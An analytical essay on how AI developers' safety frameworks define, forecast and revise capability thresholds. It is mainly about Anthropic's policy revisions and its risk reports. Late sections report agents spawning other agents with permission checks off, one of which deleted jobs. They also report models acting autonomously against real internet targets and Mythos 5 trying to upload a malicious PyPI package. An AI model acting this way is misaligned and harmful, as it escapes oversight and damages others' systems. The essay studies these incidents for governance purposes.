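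Giving up the compute interval was reasonable because training compute had become a poor guide to capabilities. The informal forecasts didn't have this problem, and they became more useful as progress accelerated. If the pace doubles, as much progress happens in the six months between reports as used to happen in a year.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last rewrote in April 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

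The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), emphasized prediction more. Its stated purpose was to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". OpenAI required a dedicated team to forecast changes in risk, issue early warnings and send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. The team also had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. OpenAI's reason for forecasting was that strong safeguards, such as better security, take time to build.

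OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI no longer ties tests to each doubling of effective compute, and instead has staff report on the capabilities and safeguards of each model the policy covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance for staff.

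Prediction still matters at the Critical level because OpenAI requires safeguards there during development as well as at release, so it has to judge a model before the model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. This kind of standard makes a precise forecast less necessary, because failing to rule out a capability is enough to trigger action.

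OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds for AI research differently, so a forecast that a model may soon cross the threshold is a much stronger claim from OpenAI than from Anthropic. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if OpenAI observes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, which can be expected rather than observed. The two companies measure progress differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but if OpenAI found the twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, it would still be far below its own Critical level.

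*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the 2025 framework with the previous version, praises the new version's more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. It expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and objects that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide. It concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

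OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks, saying it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. The 2023 version of the framework had a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing because a risk that needs a response from society as a whole may also need one from the developer. The removal ended any duty under the framework to forecast that capability. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

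### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, it promised "early warning evaluations", with a pass mark that shows when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the February 2025 version it called this mark an alert threshold. It is a warning margin expressed as a test result, and a simple version of the calculation is:

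alert threshold = critical level − (rate of gain × time until the next test)

Suppose 80 points on a test corresponds to the critical level, models gain 2 points a month, and the company tests every six months. The company should then set the alert at 68. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, it must either lower the alert to 56 or test every three months. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reserved the right to make either change if faster progress left the margin too narrow.

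Every alert threshold therefore contains a forecast, even when the company doesn't publish one. The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed rate of gain. On Google DeepMind's internal index, the rate of gain has risen by about 30% since April 2026. If the index is a fair guide to the abilities in question, a margin between the alert threshold and the critical level that was exactly wide enough in March would now have to be about 30% wider. The company also describes the critical level in terms of real-world harm and has to decide which score represents it, which is another possible source of error.

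The 2024 framework set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The 2025 version had no fixed interval, which gave the company more room to respond to a sudden acceleration but made the margin harder to check. An outsider who knows neither the interval nor the assumed rate of progress cannot work out whether an alert threshold is low enough.

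### Meta and xAI

Meta built its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 around outcomes instead of test scores. Its staff and outside experts describe scenarios in which an AI model leads to catastrophic harm, then assess whether a particular model would "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta repeats this exercise periodically to anticipate misuse, so the framework does require a kind of forecast, though it concerns attackers more than models. The forecast also depends on the rest of the industry, because if a competitor releases a model with the same ability, Meta's next model may no longer "uniquely enable" the scenario.

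xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied more on measurements. In February 2025 it published a draft policy and promised a revised one within three months, which appeared in August. The August policy contained numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. These limits are easy to check, but they measure how reliably a model refuses to help and not what it could do if it complied. A model could become far more capable without moving closer to the limit.

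### How new wording changes an old forecast

Anthropic made the change described earlier to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, on May 26, 2026. The previous threshold was that a model could "significantly help" capable teams. The new one is that a model could "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity holds such teams back, and it requires a smaller harm.

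The newer text is much more specific. Only a small number of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds of people, have the expertise. The team might have millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading universities. With the model's help, it must be able to complete the whole process from designing the agent to dispersing it. Anthropic compares this with what would be possible with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline helps forecasters because, if the comparison were with last year's models, each new model might add only a little, and none would ever count as replacing the specialist.

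Suppose a forecaster predicted in early May that Anthropic's next model would cross the threshold. If the model saves an expert team months of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs its leading virologist, the prediction is correct under the old wording and wrong under the new one. If the model can replace the virologist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, the prediction is wrong under the old wording and correct under the new one. In both cases, the model's test scores are the same under either wording.

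The AI research threshold has changed more often. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, one for replacing entry-level researchers and another for dramatically faster scaling. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic then clarified this wording twice, specifying in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

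In July, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI. In that case, AI would only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and there might be no reason to expect further acceleration. Progress now has to be at least double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

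At a hypothetical company, researchers are four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, the same as in its best years before AI helped. Without AI, gains would have fallen to 7 points a year by now.

| Reading of the threshold | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers are twice as productive (possible under version 3.0) | 4 times | Met |
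| Progress is twice what it would be without AI (possible under version 3.1) | 15 / 7 = 2.1 times | Met |
| Progress is twice that rate and also twice the earlier record (version 3.4) | 15 / 15 = 1 times | Not met |

### Are the goalposts moving?

Critics object that developers revise a threshold just as their models approach it, and the dates give this objection some support. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect, and reported that it made them about four times as productive. On April 2 Anthropic ruled out the productivity reading in favor of one that was harder to meet, and five days later it published its assessment of the model. In July it again chose the reading that was harder to meet, one week before the cutoff date for the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*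 (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by that cutoff.

The timing does not prove a motive. Anthropic said that readers had pointed out the ambiguity in version 3.0, and people notice unclear wording when they first have to apply it to a real model. The company also disclosed the changes in its changelog and discussed them in parts of the August risk report. The strongest evidence in its favour is that in November it declared the stricter threshold met, when a company determined never to meet the threshold could have revised it again.

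Other critics worry more that companies can rewrite their own thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He expects developers to work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to act on an obvious danger that their definitions missed. He would rather they honoured a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because a commitment only constrains a company when it would rather do something else. He also argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, though he credits Anthropic with openly announcing that it would no longer keep them.

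The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found in July 2026 that companies had weakened their commitments. The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, later signed a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But Anthropic's own changelog partly supports the finding, since it shows that the company dropped both the sixfold margin and the promise to define warning tests in advance. Since version 3.0, the company has also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it will not commit to carrying out those recommendations on its own.

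Defenders of the revisions reply that the early definitions were too vague to apply. Anthropic wrote in July that the AI research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the case of the hypothetical company above, two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. GovAI, commenting on the February rewrite, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

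The reply is convincing about the need for clearer definitions, but it doesn't explain why a company should apply only the new one. For one assessment after each revision, a developer could report the result under both the old and new wording. There would be much less reason for suspicion if the two results agreed, and readers could see what the revision had changed if they didn't. This would take little extra work, and more revisions are likely. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic is considering another update, this time to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models.

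### Who must forecast what

Anthropic's version 2 and OpenAI's 2023 framework appear below for comparison because they contained the most explicit forecasting duties.

| Policy | What staff must project | How often | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Whether AI-driven progress will double; future capabilities relative to competitors', in some cases | Risk reports every three to six months | Chief executive, board and staff; the public, with redactions |
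| Anthropic, version 2 (2024 to February 2026) | How test results will change before the next comprehensive round | After fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of later improvements | Internal decision-makers |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Changes in the level of catastrophic risk | Monthly | Company leaders and the board |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No regular forecast; whether a model in development may reach a Critical level | For each model the policy covers | Internal safety group and company leaders |
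| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether a model could reach a critical level before the next tests | At each round of tests, with no fixed interval | Internal safety councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Which catastrophic scenarios a model could uniquely enable | Periodically | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI, August 2025 | No capability forecast; limits apply to measured behaviour | None | None |

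## How projections are worded in published documents

Developers have often published forecasts that no policy required, usually as a sentence or two in a system card. To check such a forecast later, a reader needs to know which capability it concerns, when the developer expected it, how likely it seemed to the developer, and what the evidence was. Most published warnings name a capability and some evidence, but few give a clear date, and none of those below gives a numerical probability.

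### The warnings of 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model "may" require ASL-3 safeguards. It based this on the model's results on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The time span is clear enough, because anyone can see which model a company releases next. The probability is much less clear, because Anthropic used both "substantial probability" and "may". If the next model had not needed ASL-3 safeguards, the company could still have defended the forecast by pointing to the word "may".

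Three months later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and it has since judged that they were feasible to implement. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, which came out on the same day. The warning was correct about the safeguards, but nobody established whether Opus 4 had the capability they were meant to address.

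OpenAI also published a warning in the February 2025 card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. Its biology tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it expected them to cross that line in "the near future". The warning gave no probability or end date. OpenAI repeated it in April and June. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached its High threshold for biology, again as a precaution and without firm evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. This was almost five months after the first warning, but the wording would have been just as hard to fault if it had taken two years.

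Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro covered a shorter period. In the spring of 2025 the model passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattack capability, and Google said it was possible that later versions would reach the critical level within a few months. Google then sped up its work on safeguards, the kind of early preparation that alert thresholds are meant to prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. The warning was not wrong, because Google had only called that outcome possible.

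In December 2025, instead of making a prediction, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. It cited its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Eight weeks after the announcement, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again as a precaution.

Three of these four warnings came two to five months before stronger safeguards took effect. That is a good record, but the forecasters also decided the outcomes. A company that has warned that a model may cross a capability threshold has usually started building the safeguards, so it loses less by switching them on when the tests are unclear. Its forecast can then come true even if the model is not dangerous. An outsider who had predicted the same decisions would deserve more credit.

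### What developers wrote in 2026

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports signs that keeping catastrophic risks low could become a major challenge if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, for example to strongly superhuman systems. The evidence mainly concerned Anthropic's own methods. Models had occasionally taken actions that were clearly off limits, staff had discovered oversights late in the evaluation that could have led them to underestimate the model, and judgments of capability depended more and more on opinion. Anthropic also thought its alignment methods could easily prove inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. It gave no dates or probabilities for these warnings.

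In the card, Anthropic said it expected to revise its threshold for novel weapons, and it did so seven weeks later. This prediction was easy to check, but it was about the company's own actions rather than a model's capabilities.

The alignment assessment that Anthropic published alongside the card has a section called "Extrapolating to future models". Mythos Preview seemed better behaved than any earlier model, but Anthropic rated it riskier because it was more capable. Anthropic would therefore probably give a still higher risk rating to a much more capable model that behaved similarly. This conditional forecast implies that safeguards would have to improve faster. Staff had also found errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic thought these errors posed little danger with Mythos Preview, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more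 capable models.

Three days later Anthropic narrowed one of these forecasts. It had expected that keeping "alignment risks" low would take significant resources. The revised sentence covers only failures similar to those it had already found in Mythos Preview, and adds that even these will take significant resources. The new wording is more careful, but a reader learns less about unfamiliar failures, for which a forecast would be most useful.

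Later events only partly support the April statements. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in August, but mainly because of recent incidents, not because a more capable model had behaved as before. The warning about rigour looks better founded. rud.is describes an incident from the August risk report in which an employee's agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One of these agents deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the new agents, and the company found out only because of the deletion.

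Other documents from the second half of 2026 mostly describe the current model. In the executive summary of its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists current strengths such as novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon gives the measured rates of progress described earlier, which readers could extrapolate. xAI's framework does not require a capability forecast for its Grok models.

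OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and Axios reported that the company was slowing the model's release. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "on the cusp" because it does not imply that the model is close to the threshold. It may only mean that the tests are too easy to settle the question. But it led to a delay, while some of the stronger phrases were used only to announce that a decision would come later.

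| Date and document | Capability or risk | Time and probability given | Evidence offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Next model; "substantial probability" | Weapons-related tests | Precautionary safeguards for Opus 4 after three months |
| February 2025, OpenAI's card for deep research | Helping novices with known biological threats | "Near future"; no probability | Biology tests and the general trend | Precautionary High safeguards for ChatGPT agent after almost five months |
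| Spring 2025, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattack | A few months; "possible" | Results above the alert threshold | Gemini 3 Pro still below the critical level in November |
| December 2025, OpenAI's cybersecurity announcement | High cyber capability | Each new model; no probability | Rising scores on hacking exercises | Precautionary High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex after eight weeks |
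| February 2026, Anthropic's risk report | Automation of most research in key fields | "Next few years"; no agreed probability | None alongside the claim | Not yet settled |
| April 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview | More misalignment risk from a much more capable model | No date; "likely" | Higher risk despite better behaviour | Higher rating in August, mainly for another reason |
| August 2026, OpenAI's statement on Astra | Critical cyber capability | Upcoming model; no probability | No finding that the capability was absent | Slower release |

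### "Looking forward" in the February risk report

The entry for February 2026 comes from Anthropic's first company-wide risk report, where a reader could easily miss it. The report's "Looking forward" parts are mostly plans. Anthropic hopes to improve its defences as models get better at subverting them, and to develop new tests of AI research as the old ones saturate. For known chemical and biological weapons, it will keep looking for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). For novel weapons, it says it could extend its existing filters.

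These plans imply forecasts, since Anthropic would have little reason to prepare for models to get better at subversion if it did not expect them to. But a plan can leave out the size and timing of the change, and most of these do. The entry on AI research is only two sentences long. Under the second, Anthropic's later reports will have to be more comprehensive if it becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research.

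The actual forecast is a few pages earlier, in the description of the threat. Anthropic believed that within the next few years models could surpass humans across a broad range of abilities, and that most or all of the work of advancing fields such as robotics, energy and AI might become possible to automate. It gave no probability because its staff did not agree on one. That is at least candid, but a range of their individual estimates would have been more informative.

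Anthropic was also inconsistent about how far away the capability was. The report's summary says Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to fully automate research, while the body says it was "not at (or very close to)" that point, which is a weaker claim. The body adds that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks, and that the remaining gap was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

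METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it automated all of it. This gap was important because, by the autumn, the dispute about Anthropic's threshold was mainly over whether progress had doubled. A developer can reach that point while people still do much of the work, and a forecast about full automation would not have covered that case.

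The report's estimate of the trend soon went out of date. In February Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been relatively steady for about a year. The same month, its staff began using Mythos Preview, whose score was well above the old trend. Neither the sabotage entry nor the AI research entry under "Looking forward" mentions the new model, although early signs in training had suggested that it would be very capable. No public record shows when the people who wrote those entries learned of the signs, so the timing does not prove that they left anything out.

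### How Table 2.7.A replaces a forecast

The "Looking forward" part on sabotage is different from the other three because it includes Table 2.7.A. This is the list, mentioned earlier, of findings that would undermine the report's argument for a later model. It has 13 rows, and these five, in paraphrase, show how specific Anthropic was:

| Assumption | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model, or pretraining gains equal to a fivefold increase in compute |
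| New abilities do not defeat the alignment audit | Gains in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 frontier |
| Tests would reveal skill at deception | A new method that cuts Opus 4.6's failure rate on a sabotage test by more than half |
| Many people can see what the model does | A risky setting in which fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
| People take part in critical safety research | A critical function in which the model does nearly all the important work and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |

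The conditions take the place of a forecast by limiting when the conclusion applies. The February argument should still apply unless one of the changes occurs, in which case the company needs new evidence before relying on it again.

Readers still need probabilities to know how long the conclusion will last. Suppose that each of the 13 assumptions has a 10% chance of failing with the next model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 13 assumptions hold is

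0.9^13 ≈ 0.25

The argument would then have only a one-in-four chance of covering the next model, even though each assumption looks safe on its own. The assumptions would probably not fail independently, since a large jump in capability could break several at once. If all 13 always failed together, the argument would have a 90% chance of covering the next model. Anthropic published neither the individual probabilities nor any estimate of how closely the failures are related.

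The row on reasoning contains enough information for a rough but useful forecast of when its argument would need new support, although Anthropic never stated one. If reasoning kept improving at the early-2025 pace, a new model would reach the limit about three months after Opus 4.6, or six weeks after it at twice that pace. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so a reader who expected steady progress could have concluded that the argument would probably need new support before the next report.

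Outsiders can check only some of the conditions. Anthropic publishes scores on sabotage tests, but a reader usually cannot count a model's reinforcement learning episodes or the staff who can see its work. One sensible exception is that a minor update using less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute does not normally need a new audit if Anthropic has good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour.

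The method had already worked in practice. Anthropic (2025) included an earlier set of conditions in its pilot risk report. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, so the existing argument still covered it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not meet them.

Anthropic dropped the February table in April 2026. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, it kept February's opening sentence about near-future models almost word for word, but added only that it would probably redo its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result. The company may have decided that a fresh assessment was simpler than checking 13 conditions, and for a model as different as Mythos Preview it probably was. But the new statement leaves Anthropic to decide what is plausible, whereas the table gave outsiders some grounds for objecting if the company decided badly.

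Even the full table could not replace a capability forecast. A fivefold scale-up would mean that the old safety argument needed new support, but this condition doesn't predict whether the larger model would be dangerous or when anyone would train it. Companies need those predictions to decide when to start building safeguards, while conditions like these mainly help them decide when to stop trusting an old assessment.

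### The August report stops at the present

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is narrower. According to thezvi, its chapter on misalignment covers only risks from present models, including the unreleased Model 2. It considers the possibility that a misaligned model could corrupt its successors, but not new risks those successors might bring. He thinks such a report should project where future risks will come from and whether the company is on course to manage them. But the document is already 186 pages long, and he mostly respects the decision to leave this out.

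The faster new models are released, the sooner an assessment that covers only existing models goes out of date. Anthropic published the report on August 14, with evidence up to July 15. By September 1 it had a card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as its latest and most capable model, so the report's misalignment chapter was out of date within 18 days. The new card could fill the gap, but this kind of assessment will always depend on such updates.

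Anthropic did not apply the July cutoff strictly. According to rud.is, the main reason for the higher misalignment rating was testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards, so these results do not show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

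Anthropic also describes an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions.

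One example in the February table of what would cast doubt on Anthropic's alignment audits was a model that passed an audit and then attempted an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" with serious consequences for one of the report's risk pathways. Anthropic wrote that condition for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, so it does not strictly apply to Mythos 5. But the incident is close to the example, and a higher rating was a reasonable response.

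The August report does include forward-looking passages elsewhere. thezvi quotes Anthropic's most acute scenario for AI research, in which automated research compounds and produces the equivalent of a 10³- to 10¹⁰-fold scale-up within a year. If normal progress were ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, that would fit about 3 to 10.5 years of progress into one year. The report describes a doubling of the pace as a potential early warning of this scenario. The range is very wide, and Anthropic had no consensus on how likely the threat was. Still, the scenario shows readers what the company is worried about, which the phrase "dramatic acceleration" alone does not.

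Anthropic expects it to get harder to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. According to rud.is, Anthropic's reasons are that new data centres give attackers more places to try, models are improving faster than defences, and thieves have more to gain as the company closes off other ways to copy its models. Anthropic made these forecasts about attackers and security without giving dates, and it could have discussed future misalignment in the same way.

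### What "very low" means

In February, Anthropic summarised each risk with a verbal label. It rated the risk from automated AI research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. thezvi points out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low", "low" and "medium".

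Anthropic gave a number for the size of the harm from sabotage. It was mainly concerned with actions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, for example from 2% to 3%. But it did not tell readers how likely such sabotage was, so they could not calculate the expected harm.

Other institutions have found it necessary to define such words with numbers. The US intelligence community's analytic standards define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses the same phrase for anything up to 10%. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller by "very low", since a 5% chance of catastrophe would be alarming, but readers cannot tell how much smaller without a definition.

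Broad labels can also hide changes in risk. In April Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The added words are important because the label had not changed. If "very low" meant anything below 1%, a risk could rise ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, without changing its label, while a smaller rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change it. In June the company had to correct a label in the summary of its card for Mythos 5, as described earlier, and a reader who saw only the word "low" or "very low" could not have noticed the mistake.

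When Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" in August, it added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the increase reflected uncertainty after the incidents, and that senior staff had disagreed about it. Because the rating was a single label, Anthropic had to either understate its doubts or depart from its own argument. It could have avoided this by giving a probability range, keeping its central estimate and raising the upper end.

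### A February rating revised in August

In August, Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings, judging that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been "low" at the time rather than "very low". It made the change because of a gap in its safeguards, not because the models were more capable than it had believed.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Around 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so staff had nothing to review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even people with basic technical skills who wanted to build a known weapon.

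Anthropic then had a model check the old transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that little harm resulted, but the February rating was supposed to describe the risk at the time, and it was made without considering the feedback platforms.

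A better capability forecast would not have prevented this error. The February report described the filters in detail, but its conclusion also depended on where they were running. A list of conditions like Table 2.7.A might have helped if it had included "the filters cover all traffic from people outside the company", because someone would then have had a reason to check. But such a list can only include assumptions its writers know they are making, and here they had overlooked the platforms.

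Because of the discovery, the company now thinks that other similar problems are more likely to exist. This inference is sensible, and it applies to every rating that depends on safeguards working as designed. The April card for Mythos Preview repeated the February label for known weapons around the time Anthropic found and closed the gap.

Few developers publicly correct an old risk rating, and this correction makes Anthropic's later labels more credible. It also shows that a company can assess its earlier judgments without becoming too embarrassed to say more. Anthropic could do the same for forecasts if it made them specific enough to assess.

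### Should developers publish forecasts?

The best argument against publishing forecasts is that the methods are weak. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called evidence from trends "highly noisy and backward-looking", and described staff reports as subjective and not necessarily reliable. Barnett and Thiergart are also right that one can't tell from general progress which dangerous ability will come next. A company that published a forecast such as "40% by March" might give readers far more confidence than the evidence supports.

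Vague wording doesn't solve this problem, though, because it hides the uncertainty instead of measuring it. With numbers, anyone can compare forecasts with outcomes by using the Brier score, a standard measure of error:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "substantial probability" meant 80%, Anthropic's warning about ASL-3 would score 0.04. If it meant 30%, the score would be 0.49. One result proves little, but scores over several years would show whether a developer tends to warn too late or too often. A developer that worries about false precision can publish a range.

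Decisions about safeguards often don't need precise forecasts either. In a simple model, a company should start work early if

probability of needing the safeguard × loss from not having it > cost of starting early

If the loss would be ten times the cost of early work, that work is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%. Two forecasters who put the probability at 20% and 60% should therefore both support early work, even though they disagree a lot. The warnings of 2025 helped with this kind of decision. After its biology warning, for example, OpenAI planned a summit with government researchers and nonprofits to discuss biological defence.

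A second argument for silence is that forecasts help rivals. A detailed forecast could reveal when a company will finish a model, how much computing power it has, or which research is going well. This justifies withholding details, but Anthropic's sentence about ASL-3 seems unlikely to have helped anyone compete. Developers also share their expectations when they have a reason to. METR saw Anthropic's internal forecasts for future models in the autumn, and in November the company told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold, a judgment based on what it expected. Developers also have a commercial incentive to publish forecasts, since a warning that the next model will be dangerously capable also advertises the model. This is a reason to publish the evidence along with the forecast.

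Companies can sometimes prepare for dangerous capabilities without predicting when they will arrive. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, which the company had promised in advance, did not depend on a difficult judgment about whether the model had crossed a threshold. Acting as though a threshold is near can be safer than waiting for a reliable estimate. But this mainly helps the developer, which can also use private forecasts. Governments, hospitals and people who maintain important software need public forecasts.

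Mythos Preview is the hardest case for both sides. Offensive hacking was not one of the four risks in the February report, and Anthropic learned how good the model was at it by testing the model, so it could not have issued a specific warning much earlier. It could have announced on February 24, when staff began using the model, that a large general jump in capability was likely. Outsiders would then have had six weeks' notice before the April announcement, but they would not have known to look for software flaws in particular. Anthropic instead gave selected partners time by withholding the model from general release. This worked better than a vague forecast would have, but it depends on a company being willing to hold back its best product and on no competitor releasing a similar one first.

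On balance, developers should publish forecasts, at least for thresholds where they already have an internal estimate. A useful entry could briefly state the threshold, a period such as the next six months, a range of probabilities, the main evidence, and what would change the estimate. A company that cannot tell which capability will arrive can still forecast the size of the next jump in general capability. The next risk report should then record the outcomes, including cases where nothing happened.

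## One staff forecast, from questionnaire to published finding

In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff to forecast whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Their answers became the main evidence that Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. The public record of how this forecast changed before publication is fuller than for any other, because METR saw the questions, corresponded with Anthropic about the answers, and published what it learned.

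### Why the decision came down to 16 people

The threshold then in force required a model to be able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic, which the company considered a very high bar. A model could do most of such a researcher's short tasks and still fall below the threshold, because the job also requires steady work on long projects. Anthropic's automated tests mostly measured short tasks, and Opus 4.6 had saturated most of these tests.

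Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the rule-out limit of 0.6, on a suite of scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A model that could not do most of these tasks could not do the job, but a score above the limit meant only that the model needed a closer look. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604, so the suite had not ruled it out either.

Anthropic had other evidence of a gap. Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that passed only 66% of the complex tests, below the pass mark of 90%. In the company's records of everyday use, staff also found that the model had failed many research tasks an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. But this evidence didn't show how many of the failures better tools would fix. On one task, an experimental setup had already more than doubled the model's best result. The company needed to forecast what the model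 could do after a few months of such improvements, and it couldn't get that forecast from any of its tests.

The company set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It broadly expected that a model above the threshold would get many positive answers from staff in most or all research areas. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to conclude if a third of the staff answer yes.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted to the use of an employee survey with "Yikes". He agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that other developers' systems were worse.

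A mistaken survey result would have misled readers about Opus 4.6's abilities, but it would not have removed a safeguard. A model above the threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case that its developer had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report regardless of the survey's result.

### How five answers became none

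Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely even after three months of work. Three thought it was likely with that work, and two thought the model could already do the job. So five people (31%) initially gave answers that counted against ruling out the threshold.

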